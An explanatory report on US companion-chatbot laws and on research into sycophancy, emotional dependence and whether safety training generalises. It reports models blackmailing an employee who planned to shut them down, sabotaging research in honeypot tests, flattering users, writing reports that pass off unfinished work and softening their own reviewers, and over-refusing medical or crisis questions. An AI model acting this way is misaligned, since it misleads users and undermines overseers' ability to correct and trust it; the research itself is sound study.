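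The act contains two versions of its audit section, and which one applies depends on a separate bill, AB 1405. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the bill became law on September 9, so the second version should apply. That version omits detailed rules on auditors' independence because AB 1405 sets its own for auditors who register with the state. But registration becomes compulsory only on January 1, 2029, the day the first audits are due. An operator could apparently have its first audit done in 2028 by an unregistered auditor who has to meet little more than the act's general requirement to be an independent third party. The journalist Richard Ramos reported that the governor signed AB 1405 together with SB 813, which sets up a broader framework for independent audits of AI systems.

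Outsiders will see little of the audit results. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill as it stood in June 2026 still required yearly audits under rules set by the attorney general. That version would have sent every report to the attorney general and given qualified researchers access to anonymised data. Under the final act, the attorney general receives a summary and can demand the full report only for cause. The public gets a high-level summary on the operator's website.

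Legislators also removed the proposed audits and the count of suicidal ideation from SB 243 before it passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded an objection by the technology trade group TechNet that audits and reports would add significant costs for general-purpose models without reducing risk much. The count could not have been converted to a rate without the total number of conversations, and an operator whose detector missed many cases could have reported a misleadingly low figure.

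### Penalties at the scale of millions of conversations

SB 243 lets an injured person recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Suppose a service has 10 million relevant conversations a year and commits a violation in 1 of every 10,000. At $1,000 each, those 1,000 violations could lead to up to $1 million in damages, or ten cents per conversation. If only one in a hundred affected users can show an injury and sues, the expected cost falls to a tenth of a cent per conversation, which may be less than the cost of running a better output classifier.

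SB 1119 has higher penalties, but it is less clear how they add up. A public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If 1,000 children each received one forbidden reply, the maximum for negligence would be $5 million. But the operator's duty is to take reasonable measures, so a prosecutor might argue that the inadequate safeguard was itself the violation and affected every child who used the chatbot. With a million child users, the maximum would be $5 billion. The act doesn't define an affected child, and a court could award far less. Children and parents can sue only for actual harm. Lawmakers removed punitive damages from the bill, according to successive versions collected by CalMatters.

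Software bugs make these sums especially unpredictable. In 2025, TechNet objected that private lawsuits could punish operators for a trivial glitch, such as a missed three-hour notice. A faulty reply from a model usually affects one user, but a broken timer can omit the notice for everyone at once. An operator could go years without a violation and then commit a million in an afternoon. Under SB 243, only those users who can show an injury could sue.

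Penalties can also discourage testing. If an operator's own records show that it knew about a failure and didn't fix it, a prosecutor has better evidence that the violation was intentional, and the maximum penalty for an intentional violation is three times as high. In Connecticut, the same records would help show that the harm was foreseeable. The Colorado draft partly offsets this. Ignoring a bad result is riskier there than finding one, because the draft counts tests and prompt fixes in the operator's favour.

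### What deletion removes from the evidence

Privacy rules can leave an operator without the records it would need to prove compliance. Under the Colorado draft, operators would by default not retain minors' earlier conversations for personalisation, and they should delete data collected to check ages after the minimum time required. But the draft lets operators keep data for the minimum period needed to meet a legal or safety obligation, and it doesn't require them to delete information that can no longer reasonably be linked to a child. An operator could use these exceptions to keep evidence, although removing names from a conversation about someone's family and school may not make it anonymous.

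SB 1119 requires an operator to keep conversations for at least three years if it has acted on a credible and imminent threat, or knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations. This preserves evidence for investigations, but the preserved records will be a biased sample. If a system recognises 600 of 1,000 children in imminent danger, the operator will keep the conversations of those 600 and may delete most of the other 400. An auditor who reads only the preserved records could then conclude that the system detected nearly every case, when it missed 40% of them.

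A random sample of all conversations would avoid that bias, but it would contain few relevant cases. If 0.15% of conversations involve suicidal intent, a sample of 10,000 would include about 15 such conversations. An operator could instead sample more conversations with middling classifier scores and fewer with very low ones, then weight the results to match the full population. Clinicians could label the sample soon after collection, and the operator could delete the text and keep only the labels and scores. Nobody could then check the labels or apply a different standard to the same conversations.

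## Experiments on flattery and emotional dependence

Testers can count a chatbot's failures only if they can recognise them. This is fairly easy when a chatbot claims to be human, but harder when it is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters a user at the expense of the truth or of the user's interests. To recognise sycophancy, a tester has to know what an honest reply would have been. Emotional dependence is harder still to test for, because it develops in the user over weeks and may not show in any single reply.

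### How approval ratings produce sycophancy

Post-training rewards replies that people like, and people tend to like agreement. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he was wrong to leave litter in a park that had no bins. A pleasing answer would be that he did his best and the park should have provided bins. Fortune (2026) quotes a blunter answer from a Reddit user, that "the lack of trash bins is not an oversight" because the park expects visitors to take their litter home.

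If 60 of 100 raters prefer the pleasing answer, training can turn that modest preference into a near-constant habit. Developers often train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score r and predicts which of two answers a rater will choose. In the standard version, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A 60% preference corresponds to a gap of about 0.41 between the two scores. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty, β, for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. In theory, the best result the model can reach is

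new odds of A = old odds of A × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give either answer. With a strong penalty (β = 1), it ends up giving the pleasing answer 60% of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred it. With a weak penalty (β = 0.1), it gives the pleasing answer 98% of the time, even though 40 of the 100 raters preferred the honest one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

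OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company edited the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

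The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also found that memory of earlier chats sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

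OpenAI's pre-release tests had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of its release tests measured sycophancy, and the user trial couldn't make up for that because it relied heavily on users' approval, the same kind of evidence that had helped cause the problem.

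OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with users who enjoy flattery at first and later regret the advice. It may help less with users who have become dependent on the chatbot, since they could remain satisfied for months.

OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance. From July 2027, California's SB 1119 would probably require a new assessment of the risks to children for a similar update.

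### Legal and scientific definitions

California's lawmakers first tried to define sycophancy by its link to engagement, meaning how much people use a product. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) sets out the June version of SB 1119, in which "sycophantic" meant validating a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". Operators would have had to prevent "excessively sycophantic" replies to children, meaning validation strong enough that it would probably seriously damage a user's ability to think and choose independently. This wording closely follows California's existing definition of a dark pattern, an interface that manipulates people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make.

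The June definition would have missed much false agreement. If a chatbot agrees with a pupil who insists that her wrong algebra answer is right, it misleads her, but not for the sake of engagement. She may close the app and never come back. Her mistaken belief is also not obviously a "preference or desire".

Proving that a chatbot met the definition would also have been hard, because few companies write down that they want flattery to keep children talking. The words "or effect" would have let a prosecutor rely on usage data instead of evidence of intent, but the prosecutor would still have had to show that engagement was the main effect of the replies. That might have required an experiment with a less agreeable version of the chatbot.

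The final text, as CalMatters reproduces it, drops both terms. It bars "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", and separately bars encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. A grader can check for flattery by reading the conversation, without knowing the company's motives. But a chatbot can be sycophantic without praising anyone, for example by answering "Yes, she does" when a boy says that his friend deserves to have her private messages posted online.

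The reliance clause is vague in a different way. *A Victory for Children*, a California State Senate press release from the legislators who wrote the bill, describes the clause as aimed at "emotionally manipulative outputs that tend to foster reliance". The statute doesn't require manipulation, so a cautious lawyer might apply the clause to a sentence as ordinary as "you can talk to me about this".

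Colorado's proposed rules refer to training directly, which is rare in American chatbot law. The state's chatbot act exempts some services, depending on whether they are designed to simulate emotional companionship. Under the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, one factor in deciding this would be whether training, production and deployment "prioritized, promoted, or failed to address sycophantic behavior". Ignoring sycophancy could therefore help bring a product under the act, though it would not be a violation in itself.

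The draft doesn't define "sycophantic". The same factor also covers outputs that "simulate empathy and offer users nonjudgmental responses and continual validation". Continual validation is close to what researchers mean by sycophancy, but crisis counsellors also listen without judgement. Training a model to respond kindly to distress could therefore count as evidence that a developer's product is a companionship product, although no single factor is decisive.

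To test for dependence, the department would look for features that raise emotional intensity from one session to the next, or "reinforcement loops" that bring users back for reassurance. These criteria describe how dependence might develop better than anything in SB 1119 does, but applying them requires records of many sessions with the same user.

Researchers define sycophancy without reference to a company's motives. Earlier studies mostly measured agreement with false statements, such as a user's claim that Nice is the capital of France. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) study what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", the reply contradicts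 the user's statement but still tells them what they hoped to hear.

| Definition | What a tester needs | Example it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1119, June version: validation mainly to increase engagement, or with that main effect | Company records or usage data | Agreeing with a wrong homework answer |
| SB 1119, final text: disproportionate praise or flattery | The conversation | Agreeing, without praise, that a friend deserves revenge |
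| Factual sycophancy: agreeing with a false belief | A question with a known answer | Approving of a selfish decision |
| Social sycophancy: unwarranted approval of the user | Other people's judgement of the same situation | Cases where people themselves disagree |

### The Stanford study of advice

Cheng and most of her co-authors work at Stanford University. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, on three sets of prompts. The first contained general requests for advice. The second came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The third described harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

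| Prompts | Number | Human endorsement of the user's action | Models' average endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| General advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48% higher |
| Reddit disputes | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Harmful actions | 6,560 | No figure | 47% |

The study's best-known result is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1119 applied that figure to deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour. However, Stanford University (2026) explains that the figure comes from the advice and Reddit prompts, and that models endorsed harmful actions 47% of the time. The 49% also appears to be a difference in percentage points, since a percentage increase can't be calculated from the zero in the Reddit row. If so, the models endorsed the user's action in roughly 87% of the general advice cases, compared with 39% for people.

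Cheng and colleagues calculated the 47% only from replies that clearly approved or disapproved. The median model gave about 1,430 such replies to the 6,560 harmful statements, so it explicitly endorsed only about one in ten of the statements. Neutral replies weren't necessarily harmless, since the researchers found that people often took them as approval.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how this approval affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The sycophantic chatbot in that experiment approved of users about as often as leading commercial models did.

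| Change with the sycophantic replies | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | Up 43% to 62% | Up 25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | Down 21% to 28% | Down 10% |

Among participants who got sycophantic replies, 50% apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person, compared with 75% of those who got critical replies. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

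Participants rated the replies that had this effect 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return to the same source of advice. A company that optimises for ratings or repeat visits will therefore tend to train its model to be more sycophantic, even if nobody at the company intends it.

Some versions of the experiment varied the tone of the reply or told participants that a person had written it. Neither changed the reply's effect on their judgement, although participants trusted replies less when they thought an AI had written them. Similarly, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that an AI label did not make a chatbot less politically persuasive. The AI notices that most chatbot laws require are therefore unlikely to protect users from flattery.

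The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than from flattery making them less so. They also measured participants' intentions after a single exchange, not whether they later made up with the other person.

### Sycophancy scores for newer models

The Stanford scores are for models from the GPT-4o period, and newer ones probably behave differently. The closest recent comparison is Transluce's August 2026 evaluation, in which the newest models reinforced delusions or mania much less often than GPT-4o did. Reinforcing delusions or mania is an extreme form of sycophancy, though, and a model that does it less might still tell an angry user that his sister is entirely to blame.

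An operator could test its own model for flattery without relying on Reddit's judgement by taking real disputes and describing each one twice, once from each party's side. If the model sides with the first party in 90% of the disputes when given that party's account, and with the second party in 85% when given theirs, it must have taken both sides in at least 75% of them. Some disputes have two reasonable sides, but a model that nearly always supports whoever is writing isn't basing its answers on the facts.

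Tests of companionship behaviour need longer conversations. The Colorado draft's scenarios for minors, such as a chatbot that uses guilt to prolong a chat, would be a reasonable starting list. *The Slow Drift of Support* shows one way to run such a test, using virtual patients and recording the turn at which a model first presents itself as someone's only support.

### Warmer models and factual errors

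A friendly tone did not affect people's judgement in the Stanford experiments, where the researchers controlled the content of the replies. But training a model to be friendly can change the content of its replies.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used GPT-4o to make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer without changing their meaning or accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies and tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, using questions with known answers.

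| Type of question | Rise in error rate after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All questions, with nothing added | 7.4 |
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |
| All questions, with the user expressing sadness | 11.9 |
| All questions, with the user stating a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| All questions, with a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

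The paper's summary gives a rise in error rates of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average rises for plain questions are smaller. They are still large relative to the original models' error rates, which increased by about 60% on average. In one example, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the three researchers work, describes a warm model that treated coughing as a useful response to a heart attack, although most models identify this as a hoax.

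Several checks suggest that warmth caused the increase in errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, their error rates stayed about the same or fell. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and, except for the smallest model, did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A company could therefore run these tests on a warmer model and miss the problem.

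System prompts that told the model to be warm had a similar effect, but it was smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning. An operator that rents a model therefore can't assume that the supplier's accuracy scores still apply after it prompts the model to act like a devoted friend.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible causes. People often soften the truth to protect a relationship, so warmth and agreement may often appear together in the text that models learn from. Raters may also reward warmth over correctness. Under either explanation, different training could break the association. The researchers used fairly simple fine-tuning. Large developers use more elaborate methods that may avoid some of the errors, while developers of small companion apps are more likely to use simple ones.

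Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, looked for a way to avoid such damage. They found that warmth training also made models easier to manipulate into harmful output. This differs from the Oxford result on harmful requests, perhaps because the tests or training data were different. To address the problem, they rewrote the users' messages in the training data to make the users disagreeable, and paired those messages with warm, calming replies. This gave the model many examples of staying kind without giving in. The method improved safety in experiments on four models, which suggests that at least part of the damage from warmth training comes from the choice of training examples.

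### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Sycophancy is visible in a chatbot's writing, but to study dependence, researchers have to follow the users. In the largest experiment to do so, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to one mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally expressive voice) and one type of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended), which made nine groups. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, problematic use and emotional dependence, which covers distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

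People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels of each. But participants chose how long to talk, so this doesn't show that the chatbot caused the harm. Someone whose marriage was failing that month might have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more.

The random assignment should give better evidence about cause, and OpenAI described the trial as a way to identify the effects of specific features. The March 2025 version of the paper reported that both voices led to slightly less loneliness and dependence than text when the analysis controlled for time spent. It also reported that personal conversations made people slightly lonelier but less dependent. However, another version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*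 (2025), reports detecting no significant effects from the experimental conditions. Because the two versions conflict, a developer shouldn't choose a design based on the earlier results.

Average loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. Every participant used a chatbot, so the study could not show whether these changes would have happened without one. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the change of season could explain them.

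The trial also involved very little use by the standards of companion apps. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Over four weeks, the average came to about two and a half hours, which is less than the three hours of continuous use after which several state laws require a reminder. Most participants had never used a companion chatbot, their average age was 40, and their dependence scores were low after the first week (1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5). The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether companion apps are safe or harmful for a lonely fifteen-year-old who talks to one all evening.

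### Reducing dependence without coldness

A woman might tell a chatbot that she shouted at her sister at their father's funeral, that nobody else in the family cared about him, and that the chatbot is the only one who understands her.

A sycophantic reply would tell her that she was right to shout and that the chatbot will always understand. A cold one would say that the chatbot is an AI, give her a phone number and stop. A better reply could acknowledge how painful it is to grieve alone, and ask what happened before the argument and how her sister was coping that day. It could then ask whether anyone else who knew her father might want to talk about him.

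The better reply is as warm as the sycophantic one but leaves out the approval of what she did and the claim to a special bond. It also adds the sister's point of view, which the sycophantic replies in the Stanford study often omitted. If the user were a sixteen-year-old in California, SB 1119 would probably bar the sycophantic reply because it claims a special relationship. The flattery clause might not apply, since that reply never praises her.

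The experiments give some reason to think that developers can make chatbots safer while keeping them warm. In the Stanford experiments, approval distorted people's judgement even when the tone was neutral, so warmth itself was not the cause. Cheung and Yang made warm models safer by changing the training examples. Neither version of the paper on the MIT trial found that the expressive voice made people more dependent than text did, though participants used the chatbot for only a few minutes a day. Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement from skilled therapists, but they consider it an open question whether either method would preserve both qualities.

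How a developer combines the two rewards could matter a lot. Suppose graders give the sycophantic reply 10 for warmth and 3 for honesty, and the better reply 7 for each. If the developer adds the scores, the better reply wins 14 to 13. If a new signal from user ratings doubles the weight on warmth, the sycophantic reply wins 23 to 21. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes a similar shift, in which a new signal weakened the one that had been restraining the model. Using the lower of the two scores would avoid this, because extra warmth could not make up for a 3 in honesty. It would also penalise a reply that is accurate but cold.

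A developer also has to check that a change meant to reduce dependence doesn't make crisis responses worse. A model that learns to send people elsewhere whenever they mention a feeling would probably score well on a dependence test, but it would do badly with someone who has nobody else to talk to that night. SB 1119 partly addresses this problem. Its crisis protocol for children requires "timely in-service support", and its list of forbidden behaviours still lets a chatbot give a child information about abuse, neglect or bullying. The safest policy is to run the crisis and sycophancy tests on the same version of the model and release it only if neither set of results has got worse.

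The training examples should also include users who are right. If every example rewards disagreement, the model may learn to find fault with everyone. It might criticize a woman who asks whether she was wrong to leave a husband who hit her, when an honest model would tell her plainly that she wasn't.

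## Training experiments on whether conduct rules carry over to honesty

Researchers call it generalisation when training a model on one set of situations changes its behaviour in others. The change can be unwanted, as when a model learns from examples of disagreement to find fault with everyone, but it can also be useful. Suppose a developer trains a companion model on thousands of conversations in which a character truthfully says that it is an AI. The training might also make the model more honest when a user asks whether her short story is good enough to send to a magazine, or it might make no difference. The model might also learn only what the grader checks, and so admit to being an AI when asked directly but still tell people it has been married for eleven years.

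Researchers don't seem to have tested whether training a model to follow a rule from a chatbot statute affects its honesty. The most detailed evidence comes from attempts to stop AI agents from committing blackmail and sabotage, so applying it to companion chatbots takes some guesswork.

### Anthropic's blackmail experiments

In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI working for an organisation reads emails showing that an employee who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. Researchers call this kind of test a honeypot because it tempts the model to misbehave.

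In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude did this and what training would stop it. They concluded that Claude 4's safety training had a gap because nearly all of it consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of the model using tools to carry out a task. In the unfamiliar setting, the model apparently fell back on patterns from its initial training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Companion characters usually have their own names, so an operator should check that its supplier's safety training still works under those names.

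The researchers then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three honeypots (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime). The amounts are in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| An AI resists a similar temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI's ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
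| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training the model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar situations barely helped. The examples worked much better when the AI in them also explained why the tempting action was wrong. To get those explanations, the researchers told the model that wrote the examples to think about honesty and established rules, and deleted that instruction before training.

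The advice examples were less like the test because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. They still matched the best result with about 1/28 of the data.

The difference was larger in a separate automated audit that covers many other kinds of misconduct. Training on test-like scenarios did not improve the audit results, and the model trained on advice did best overall. Anthropic had seen something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model it had trained on artificial honeypots. That model almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5.

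*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, concludes that training on test-like scenarios makes the test less informative in a way that is hard to notice. Chatbot operators could easily make this mistake by training a model on conversations built from Colorado's draft list of behaviours to test. The model would probably score well, but the scores would be weaker evidence of how it treats a child in a conversation the list doesn't cover.

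Not every discussion of ethics helps. Claude had rewritten every piece of advice to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped this step, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The quality of the replies therefore mattered a great deal, and the experiments don't fully separate its effect from that of including reasons. The deleted instruction had also told the model to be "deeply opposed to deception", so the better examples may have worked partly because they showed firmer commitments.

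Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. A large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. These models were at an earlier stage of training than those in the table, so the rates aren't comparable. Many of the stories showed an AI handling a difficult conversation with a user, for example by setting a boundary or staying calm. These stories are the part of the study closest to what a companion chatbot does, but the researchers measured their effect only on blackmail and other agent misconduct, not on lonely or distressed users.

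### When training stays narrow and when it spreads

Seven months later, another team at the same company was more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as people intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement comes from a statement of research plans and is less detailed than an experiment, but the team investigates why Claude misbehaves. It is also compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, in which the obvious method failed and the successful ones took many attempts to find.

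OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a result that is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's. OpenAI trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs before post-training. The documents about misaligned AIs made the model behave worse in situations close to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason through problems. In more realistic tests, the kind of document the model had read made no substantial difference.

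Anthropic found that the benefit of its documents survived later reinforcement learning, but its training environments were aimed at harmlessness, which would tend to reinforce the same behaviour, while OpenAI's later training was in reasoning. The documents and models also differed. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes another experiment in which teaching models the content of their own behavioural guidelines improved how they generalised from later training. If an operator buys a model trained on principles and then fine-tunes it to play devoted characters, the principles may not survive.

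Training can also have unwanted effects on behavior it didn't target. Oxford researchers trained models to be warmer by changing only the style of the training replies, but the models also made more factual errors.

Everyday use provides some evidence that models learn to satisfy their checkers. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that write reports persuading reviewers that unfinished work is done. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer had been told to look for that exact kind of cheating. When the systems set up their own reviewers, their instructions sometimes made the reviews much less critical. The author tentatively blames "a learned general tendency to downplay issues". These are one person's observations of AI doing technical work, and they don't establish the cause. But developers also train companion models with automated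 graders, and a model that has learned what a grader scores highly could technically comply with a rule on flattery while still telling users what they want to hear.

### Safety training that produces wrong answers

Developers usually look for side effects of safety training by counting how often the model refuses harmless requests. The measured side effects can be small, as they were with the system prompt that made Claude Fable 5.1 safer in long conversations about self-harm.

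Counting refusals misses cases where the model answers incorrectly. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

The researchers traced the errors to the model's attention mechanism, where internal signals for harm and refusal together reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. When they suppressed a single refusal signal, accuracy rose to 93%. A model that always chose the wrong answer on purpose would have scored close to zero, so a score near 50% looks more like guessing.

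Goel and colleagues call this work preliminary, and the model is old. A similar effect in a consumer chatbot could be dangerous. For example, a man who says he is going to drive home drunk and asks whether coffee will sober him up needs to hear that it won't. A refusal would be unhelpful, but a confident "yes" could get someone killed. An operator can check for this by asking factual questions with and without a sign of risk in the conversation and comparing how many answers are correct.

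### OpenAI's revised Model Spec

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The company also removed much of its detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

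The values don't permit a model to ignore rules it dislikes. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* had already explained that models should follow a chain of command, even when some people would disagree with the result. If models obeyed only the instructions that OpenAI considered good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone. OpenAI can include a statutory rule in this system as a boundary that developers and users can't remove.

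In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He argues that it still consists of rules of action, while Claude's constitution emphasises character. He also objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. That is a significant weakness if Anthropic's results apply here, because Anthropic's best training examples were difficult cases with carefully reasoned answers.

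Mowshowitz quotes a rule that applies directly to models that behave well only when checked. Unless explicitly instructed otherwise, a model must treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a test. OpenAI said its current models don't fully meet the new Spec and that it is exploring other training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters story. In its earlier tests of compliance with the whole document, OpenAI reported scores of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking.

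### How mandates could help

Some statutory rules require what an honest model would do anyway. For example, when a user asks a chatbot character whether she is talking to a person, the lawful reply is the true one. A developer can therefore train the model on the reason for the rule, which is that people need to know what they are talking to before they decide how far to trust it. The same reason applies when a user asks a character how it knows so much about her medication. Anthropic's results suggest that training that includes the reason is more likely to produce an honest answer to the medication question than training on "I'm an AI" alone, though nobody has measured this.

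Limits on flattery should help in a similar way. If a sixteen-year-old asks whether her scholarship essay is ready, a model that can't call it brilliant may be more likely to mention that the second page repeats the first. But the model could also comply with a bland remark about how hard she must have worked. California's SB 1119 forbids excessive praise but doesn't require useful criticism, so the developer still has to reward honesty separately.

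Laws can also change how much companies gain from pleasing users. If only one company makes its chatbot more candid, it may lose users to a more flattering competitor. A rule that binds both would remove some of that competitor's advantage, though no study has measured whether any chatbot law has had this effect. California's limits on flattery will protect only children, so companies will still have a commercial reason to flatter adults.

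### How mandates could do harm

A man might tell a chatbot that his brother killed himself ten years ago today and ask for help writing a few words to read to their parents. A model with good judgment might ask what his brother was like, help with the speech, and gently check how he is coping. If the model has instead learned to answer any mention of suicide with a fixed paragraph and a phone number, it would treat him as an emergency and not help him write the speech.

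Operators like scripts because they are easy to approve and grade. The risk is greatest if developers train models on them, since scripts may then displace better replies in conversations that only resemble a crisis. Anthropic's first dataset contained thousands of replies that did the right thing without much thought, and training on them taught the model little that carried over. This result gives some indirect support for the concern, but it does not show that scripts make a model worse.

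Under SB 243, California will collect a yearly count of referrals. This could add to the problem if an operator treats a high count as proof of diligence and rewards its model for referring people. That would be the operator's mistake, since the law gives no benefit for a higher count.

Liability can also make refusing to answer look safer than answering truthfully. The final text of SB 1119, as CalMatters reproduces it, requires reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from "attempting to diagnose or treat" a child's physical or mental health, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device. Suppose a fifteen-year-old runner says that she keeps fainting and hasn't had a period for four months, and asks what could cause that. A truthful answer would be that there are several possible causes, including eating too little for the amount she trains, and that she should see a doctor soon.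 A cautious lawyer might call this an attempt at diagnosis and prefer that the chatbot reply, "I can't give medical advice."

The act probably doesn't require that refusal, because giving general information about possible causes is different from telling a girl which condition she has. The act's exception for information about abuse and bullying also covers "other unsafe circumstances". But an operator can more easily imagine being sued over a bad medical answer than over an unhelpful one. If the operator trains the model to avoid the subject, the girl may take longer to learn that she needs a doctor. The developer could reduce this risk by training on such questions with a grader that penalises evasive replies as well as diagnoses.

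### Telling a child that a chatbot is conscious

The June 2026 version of SB 1119 would have required measures to prevent a chatbot from telling a child that it is "sentient, conscious, or human", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final act adds "capable of emotion" to that list but requires only reasonable measures.

The ban on claiming to be human has a simple factual basis. Claims about consciousness are harder to judge, because there is no agreed test for it and experts disagree about whether an AI could have it. For example, a nine-year-old about to close the app might ask, "Will you be lonely when I'm gone?"

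The act bars a chatbot from claiming to be conscious but doesn't require it to deny consciousness. The reply "Yes, I'll miss you" would break this rule. "No, I can't feel anything" would comply, but it states as fact something that nobody has established. On an ordinary reading, the chatbot may also express uncertainty, for example by saying, "You don't need to worry about me. I'm a computer program, and I'm not waiting for you between messages. People are still working out whether a program could ever feel anything, but nobody has shown that I can."

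An uncertain statement can still do harm. A romantic character that says "nobody can prove I don't love you" makes no definite claim, but a lonely teenager may take it to mean that the character loves them. That is a reason to judge the whole reply by what the child would reasonably understand from it. The suggested answer to the nine-year-old puts the reassurance first for the same reason.

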